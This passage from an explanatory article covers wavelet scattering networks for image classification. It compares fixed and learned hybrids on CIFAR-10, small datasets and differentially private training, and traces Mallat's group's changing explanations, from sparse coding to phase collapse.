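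With fixed wavelets and all of CIFAR-10, the standard arrangement reached 92.3% accuracy and a random one 85.4%. The standard coverage of scales and orientations therefore adds about 7 points, even when a strong learned network follows the wavelets. Training the 64 wavelet parameters raised accuracy to 93.6% from the standard start and 93.4% from the random one, so the starting point hardly matters with enough data. A wide ResNet working directly on pixels reached 96.8%, so tuning the wavelets closes less than a third of the gap between the fixed hybrid and full learning.

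Training also made the wavelets more selective for orientation on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, and less selective on textures. Small rotations, shears and enlargements of an X-ray changed the tuned network's output about as little as they changed the standard network's. This measurement covers only a few deformations and does not prove that Mallat's theorem holds for the tuned filters.

### Small training sets

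As with the handwritten digits, built-in geometry should help most when training images are few. In 2017, Oyallon and colleagues trained a hybrid and a wide ResNet on small random subsets of CIFAR-10. The 2021 experiments repeated the test with AutoAugment, a stronger recipe for distorting the training images. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training images | Hybrid, 2017 | Wide ResNet, 2017 | Hybrid, 2021 | Tuned hybrid, 2021 | Wide ResNet, 2021 |
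|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 43.2 | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| 500 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| 1,000 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

In the 2017 test, the hybrid was clearly better with 100 and 500 images, but its two-point lead with 1,000 images was no larger than the statistical uncertainty. With AutoAugment, the fixed hybrid led only with 100 images, and the wide ResNet was more accurate with 500 or more.

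A network trained on distorted copies learns some of the tolerance that scattering has by design, which probably explains why the advantage shrinks. However, AutoAugment's distortions come from an automatic search that used labelled images, so a network that uses them to train on 100 images benefits indirectly from many more.

The advantage lasts longer on other kinds of image. *Parametric Scattering Networks* reports 68.8% for the fixed hybrid and 51.2% for the wide ResNet on KTH-TIPS2, a texture collection with 1,188 training images. With 500 chest X-rays, the hybrid reaches 89.1% and the ResNet 86.0%. None of these networks was pretrained on another dataset, although pretraining is often the more realistic alternative when labelled images are scarce.

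The hybrid's first reported result on the STL-10 image dataset needs a correction. STL-10 contains 5,000 labelled training images in ten categories and 100,000 unlabelled ones. The standard protocol is to train on ten predefined sets of 1,000 labelled images and average the results. An early preprint of the 2017 paper reported 86.5% accuracy for the hybrid, against 70.1% for the best CNN trained only on labelled images. In the journal version, Oyallon and colleagues followed the standard protocol, and the hybrid reached 76.0%. When trained on all 5,000 labelled images, it reached 87.6%. This is close to the preprint's figure, so the preprint had probably compared a hybrid trained on 5,000 images with a CNN trained on 1,000.

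The corrected lead over that CNN is 5.9 points instead of 16.4. The hybrid is level with the best listed method that learned from the unlabelled images, which reached 75.4%. On the full 5,000 images, it leads such methods by 87.6% to 81.3%. The correction weakens the claim considerably, but the result is still useful given that the hybrid did not use the unlabelled images.

### Training with privacy guarantees

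Scarce data is one way to make learning hard, and privacy is another. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. A training method M is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small number. A smaller ε means stricter privacy. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each image on every training step and then adds random noise.

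Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, found that fixed scattering outputs worked better than end-to-end learning under differential privacy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 3, a CNN trained from pixels reached 59.2% accuracy, a linear classifier on scattering outputs reached 67.0%, and a small CNN on the same outputs reached 69.3%. Without the privacy constraint, the end-to-end CNN was the most accurate.

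The scattering models did better because they learned faster. Noise makes small training steps necessary, and the privacy budget limits how many there can be. Even without noise, the scattering models learned faster with equally small steps. Tramèr and Boneh ruled out the explanation that these models did better because they have fewer parameters for the noise to disturb. Shrinking the CNN from 551,000 parameters to 168,000, about as many as the linear classifier has, made little difference.

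They also showed that end-to-end CNNs overtook scattering when given about ten times as much private training data. Features learned from public images did far better than either, reaching 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2.

Fixed features no longer have a general advantage in private training. De and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 0.5 with large networks and extensive pretraining. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) reports that features learned without labels work better than scattering features.

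Scattering remained competitive for longer when no public photographs were used for pretraining. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, Tramèr and Boneh's scattering models reached 60.3% accuracy, and a wide ResNet trained by De and colleagues' method reached 56.8%. At ε = 3 the two were level. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) then raised the figure at ε = 1 to 72.3% by pretraining a network on synthetic images from a randomly initialised image generator. These images contain no real objects, so pretraining on them uses none of the privacy budget. A network can thus learn a more useful prior than the scattering transform without pretraining on photographs.

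More recent gains on this benchmark are not always comparable. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% at ε = 1, but its method protects the training images and not their labels, a weaker guarantee than DP-SGD's.

Scattering does better on medical images, which are a more realistic test. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) includes a hybrid of scattering and a CNN in its comparison. The table shows results on EyePACS, a collection of retina photographs, as area under the curve (AUC) in per cent, where 50 is equivalent to guessing.

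| Network | Public images used | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet from scratch | None | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| Scattering + linear classifier | None | 59.8 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| Tang and colleagues' method, linear classifier | None | 61.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| Scattering + CNN | None | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Wide ResNet, pretrained | ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 |

The hybrid is the best of the networks that use no public images, but networks pretrained on ImageNet beat it at every privacy level. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays about six times as large, the hybrid performed about as well as pretrained models. At ε = 3 it scored 82.2, compared with 82.0 for the best linear classifier on a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion captioned web images. Mokhtari and colleagues found that the pretrained models moved ahead as the privacy requirement was relaxed.

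## Mallat's account of what wavelets miss and what must be learned

Mallat's explanation of the gap changed as his group ran more experiments. In 2015, Oyallon and Mallat still considered better geometric priors a promising way to improve image classification, although they did not know which further transformations to build in.

Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, gave reasons to doubt that anyone could list the relevant transformations in advance. In the first layers, these may be physical, such as rotation, scaling or a change of lighting. In deeper layers, they have to connect quite different patterns of the same class, such as chairs of different styles, and nobody has a formula that turns one style of chair into another. Training adjusts the filters directly, without computing the groups of transformations, which Mallat calls a "mathematical ghost" behind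 the filters.

He also identified a problem with the wavelets themselves. The modulus can bring two images closer together but cannot push them apart. Suppose one image has a wavelet response of 1 at some position and another has −1 there. The difference is 2 before the modulus and 0 after it. If the second response is 0 instead, the difference is 1 both before and after. Images therefore stay distinct if their responses are sparse, with most close to zero, and the few large ones occur in different places. The modulus may lose structures whose wavelet responses are not sparse.

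Mallat illustrated this by reconstructing images from scattering outputs averaged over the whole image. An image with very sparse wavelet responses was recovered almost perfectly, apart from a shift. The reconstruction of a motorcycle lost the patterns a classifier would need. He concluded that filters must adapt to the patterns that distinguish the classes.

By 2019, the emphasis had moved to clutter. Zarka and colleagues wrote that scattering handles shifts and small deformations, but that clutter and variation in the patterns themselves dominate complex photographs. They argued that removing these while keeping the classes apart requires some supervised learning. In his 2020 lecture *A Harmonic Analysis View of Deep Network Theory*, Mallat asked whether a network could use priors to classify images without learning and, if not, what it would need to learn. His group investigated this by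 adding limited kinds of learning to scattering networks.

### A dictionary that removes clutter

In their 2019 paper, Zarka and colleagues placed a learned matrix, called a dictionary, after a fixed scattering network. The dictionary D has 2,048 columns, each a pattern of scattering coefficients. At every position of a 14×14 grid, the network approximates the scattering vector β by a combination of a few columns. It looks for non-negative weights α that minimise

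½‖β − Dα‖² + λ · Σ αₘ

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises large weights. A larger λ leaves fewer weights above zero. The resulting α is a sparse code.

Twelve layers compute the code. They start from α₀ = 0, and each applies

αₙ = max(0, αₙ₋₁ + Dᵀ(β − Dαₙ₋₁) − λₙ)

Each layer compares every dictionary column with the part of β that the current code leaves out. It raises the weights of columns that match, subtracts a threshold λₙ and sets negative weights to zero. The threshold falls from layer to layer, so the strongest matches enter the code first. Training fits the dictionary, the final λ and the classifier together. It also fits a linear operation that first reduces the 1,539 scattering channels to 256.

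The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with the same kind of MLP classifier throughout.

| Input to the classifier | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering alone | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| Approximation Dα | 56.9 | 79.3 |
| Sparse code α | 59.2 | 81.0 |
| Code computed with a second learned matrix | 62.8 | 83.7 |
| AlexNet features | 56.5 | 79.1 |

The result for Dα is the best evidence for the clutter explanation. Only about 4% of the weights in α are above zero, and Dα differs from β by about half the length of β. Although the approximation discards this much, top-5 accuracy is 14 points higher than with scattering alone. Leaving out the reduction to 256 channels, or replacing it with PCA, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, while leaving out the sparse code lowered it by almost 16.

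The most accurate version replaces Dᵀ in each layer with a second learned matrix, and its layers no longer minimise the expression above. Zarka and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence if the number of non-zero weights times the largest correlation between different columns is below one half. This product was about 60 with one matrix, where the computation converged anyway, and about 300 with two, where it did not. The network was therefore most accurate when it was not computing a true sparse code, which suggests that sparsity was not the whole explanation.

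### Mixing channels between the wavelet layers

*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) moved the learning inside the scattering network. After each layer of fixed wavelets and rectified linear units, a learned 1×1 convolution mixes the channels and reduces their number. The Shared Local Encoder also used learned 1×1 convolutions, but only after the last wavelet.

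To measure how well each layer separates the classes, they used the Fisher ratio. Centre the outputs so that their overall mean is zero. Let μ_c be the mean output for class c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within a class, averaged over all classes. The ratio is

F = average over c of μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

For a single output and two classes with means +m and −m, each with variance v, the ratio F is m²/v. Doubling the distance between the means quadruples F, and halving the variance doubles it. A network can therefore raise F by separating the class means or by concentrating each class around its mean.

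Fixed wavelets followed by a rectifier can separate class means. In this network the wavelets come in pairs of opposite sign, so each response u gives two outputs, max(u, 0) and max(−u, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives back u, so a linear classifier loses nothing and may do better. For example, if the responses for two classes follow Gaussian distributions with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, their means are equal before the rectifier and about 0.4 and 0.8 after it. Zarka and colleagues prove that this step never lowers the Fisher ratio, but the guarantee does not extend to the mixing step, which discards some channels.

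For concentration they added soft thresholding,

T(u) = sign(u) · max(|u| − λ, 0)

which sets small values to zero and shrinks the others by λ. A learned 1×1 convolution first expands the channels, and its transpose reduces them again after the threshold. This treats variation within a class as noise. In their theorem, each class is a mixture of Gaussian clusters with noise variance σ² in d dimensions. If the cluster centres are sparse enough, thresholding reduces the noise part of the variance from σ²d to an amount that grows only as log d. The theorem does not give a precise bound on the Fisher ratio.

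These are the errors in per cent with a linear classifier:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 27.7 | 73.0 | 54.1 |
| With learned mixing | 12.8 | 42.3 | 20.5 |
| With mixing and soft thresholding | 8.0 | 31.4 | 11.6 |
| With mixing and thresholded rectifiers | 7.6 | 29.7 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 8.8 | 30.2 | 10.9 |

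Mixing alone more than halves the error on CIFAR-10 and roughly matches AlexNet on ImageNet. A thresholded rectifier, max(u − λ, 0), works slightly better than soft thresholding because it can also separate the means. The Fisher ratio is only loosely related to the error. On ImageNet it rises from 2 for fixed scattering to 18 with mixing and 51 with soft thresholding, but it is only 44 with the thresholded rectifier, even though the rectifier makes fewer errors than soft thresholding.

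The position of the learned layers matters too. In his lecture, Mallat reported that a complete fixed scattering network followed by a single learned mixing and thresholding stage had an error of 18% on CIFAR-10 and a top-5 error of 30% on ImageNet. With such a stage after every wavelet layer, the errors fell to 7.8% and 13%. This fits his 2016 argument that each layer has to prepare its output for the next.

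The ImageNet network has fixed spatial filters and fewer layers than ResNet-18 (12 against 18), but many more parameters (31.2 million against 11.7 million). This is because the wavelets turn every channel into 33 (eight orientations in four phases each, plus one blurred copy), and the learned convolution must reduce them again. The last such convolution takes 512 × 33 channels to 512, which alone requires about 8.7 million weights.

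### From sparsity to phase collapse

Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, revised the group's explanation. Their new network has no thresholds. Each layer computes

xⱼ₊₁ = |W Pⱼ xⱼ|

where Pⱼ is a learned 1×1 convolution and W a fixed set of complex wavelets with a blurring filter. The modulus is the only non-linear function. Guth and colleagues call its removal of the phase "phase collapse".

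Small shifts of an image mainly change the phase of its wavelet responses. If the images in a class are equally likely to appear at any nearby position, all phases occur equally often and the mean response is zero. This holds for every class, so a linear classifier can't separate the classes by their means. The modulus removes the phase, so the mean of |x ∗ ψ| can differ between classes. Soft thresholding changes the size of a response but keeps its phase, so the class means remain zero at any threshold.

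The network had a top-1 error of 35.9% on ImageNet. Collapsing every phase also removes information about position. That information can help classify an image because, for instance, the sky is usually at the top of a photograph. Guth and colleagues therefore added skip connections, which pass both W Pⱼ xⱼ and its modulus to the next layer. The error fell to 30.1%, level with ResNet-18.

They then replaced the modulus with functions that keep the phase and change only the size. These are the errors on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

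| Non-linear function | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| Soft thresholding, learned thresholds | 36.7 | 22.5 |
| Three other functions that keep the phase | 38.5 to 40.7 | 17.0 to 19.5 |

Without skip connections, the thresholding network does worse than fixed scattering, which has an error of 27.7% with no learned mixing. Learned mixing evidently helps these networks little unless something removes the phases.

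This revises the group's earlier account. Guth and colleagues list the 2019 dictionary paper and the 2020 paper on separation and concentration among the works that interpret deep networks as computing sparse codes. The networks in both papers also contained rectifiers or moduli, and they now attribute the accuracy mainly to these. The earlier measurements still stand, and thresholding did reduce the CIFAR-10 error from 12.8% to 8.0% in a network with rectifiers. In the new account, thresholding cannot separate the class means, but it helps once they are separated.

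Repeating the change of coordinates does not help much, because a sparse representation leaves much of its randomness in the phases. If the phases are completely random, no change of coordinates can make the signal much sparser. Numerical tests suggest that the average sum of absolute values can fall by at most about 11%.

Guth and colleagues conclude that phase collapse is necessary and sufficient to separate the classes of complex images. They have shown that it is sufficient to reach the accuracy of ResNet-18. Their case that it is necessary is weaker, because it depends on which alternatives they tried and on theorems about idealised random signals.

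Discarding phase is also a poor choice when the output must be an image. Marrakchi and Matei (2026), in *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions*, removed noise from photographs with a fixed scattering stage and a learned decoder. They measured quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where higher is better. Standard scattering reached 24.19 dB. Keeping full resolution, with smaller averaging windows at fine scales, raised this to 26.36 dB, and passing the phases to the decoder raised it to 27.39 dB. Shuffling the positions of the phases in their final network lowered quality by 1.26 dB, and shuffling the moduli lowered it by 0.25 dB.

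The final network reached 27.41 dB, compared with 29.27 dB for DnCNN, a learned network. Marrakchi and Matei attribute the gap to the fixed, interpretable encoder. But BM3D, a hand-designed method from 2007, reaches 28.57 dB, so the lack of learned filters cannot be the only reason. Fixed wavelets did not help with scarce data here either. With a tenth of the training images, the gap to DnCNN grew from 1.86 to 2.81 dB.

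### How much of the mixing does training determine?

Two networks trained from different random starting points end up with different weights, even if they classify equally well. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, proposed that most of this difference is irrelevant. In the Gaussian version of their "rainbow" model, each neuron's weights are a random draw from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution. Training determines only the covariance, which fixes the directions in which the weights tend to be large.

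The model gives a way to generate new networks without training their mixing weights individually. One estimates the covariances from a trained network, then draws a new first layer at random. Its outputs are approximately a rotated version of the original layer's outputs, so one finds the best-fitting rotation and applies it to the next layer's covariance before drawing that layer's weights. The remaining layers are drawn the same way.

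Guth and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with learned scattering networks. When the layers were wide enough, the sampled networks classified about as accurately as the trained ones. The covariances also had low rank, so only a limited number of directions mattered in each layer. PCA on a layer's inputs, which uses no labels, approximated these directions well.

For these networks, the essential result of training is a set of directions at each layer, and individual weights matter much less. It is unclear how far this extends to other networks. Guth and colleagues themselves consider the Gaussian version too restrictive to describe all trained networks.

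### Does learned mixing concede the critique?

Critics of fixed filters can fairly cite these results in their favor. The networks that match ResNet-18 learn their channel mixing from labels at every layer, and the 2020 version needs more than twice as many parameters. None of the learned scattering networks in the group's 2020 and 2021 papers reaches the 7% top-5 error that Mallat's slides list for ResNet-50.

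The defence is that the spatial filters still need no learning, and a recent study of textures gives this some support. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) built a CNN that initially computes the scattering transform exactly, then trained its filters while penalising departures from their starting values. They compared it with fixed scattering, the same CNN started from random filters, and a network based on Zarka and colleagues' design, which keeps the wavelets fixed and learns the mixing.

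With very little training data, the tuned CNN was the most accurate. Most of its filters stayed close to wavelets, although the least wavelet-like ones drifted further as the training set grew. On MINC-2500, the least texture-like of the four datasets, the fixed-wavelet network overtook it as the data increased. Learning the spatial filters therefore gave no advantage on the images where one might most expect it to help. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning those filters, because the tuned CNN can also mix channels and the fixed-wavelet network had almost four times as many parameters on that dataset.

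There is a further difficulty with the claim that these networks learn no spatial filters. For any weights w_l,

Σ w_l · (x ∗ ψ_l) = x ∗ (Σ w_l · ψ_l)

so a weighted sum of wavelet responses is the response of a single new filter. An ordinary 3×3 filter is likewise a weighted sum of nine fixed filters, each of which picks out one pixel. Learned mixing can therefore create new spatial filters whenever it has access to responses that still contain their phases. Skip connections provide such responses, and in the 2020 network the mixing can recover them by subtracting the paired outputs.

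The phase-collapse network without skip connections is a stricter test, because every wavelet response passes through the modulus before any mixing. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is 64.1%, about 8 points above AlexNet and 6 below ResNet-18. Fixed spatial filters can therefore considerably outperform AlexNet if the network learns how to mix channels. Adding skip connections closes the gap with ResNet-18. These connections both preserve position and let the network form new filters, and Guth and colleagues' experiments do not separate the two effects.
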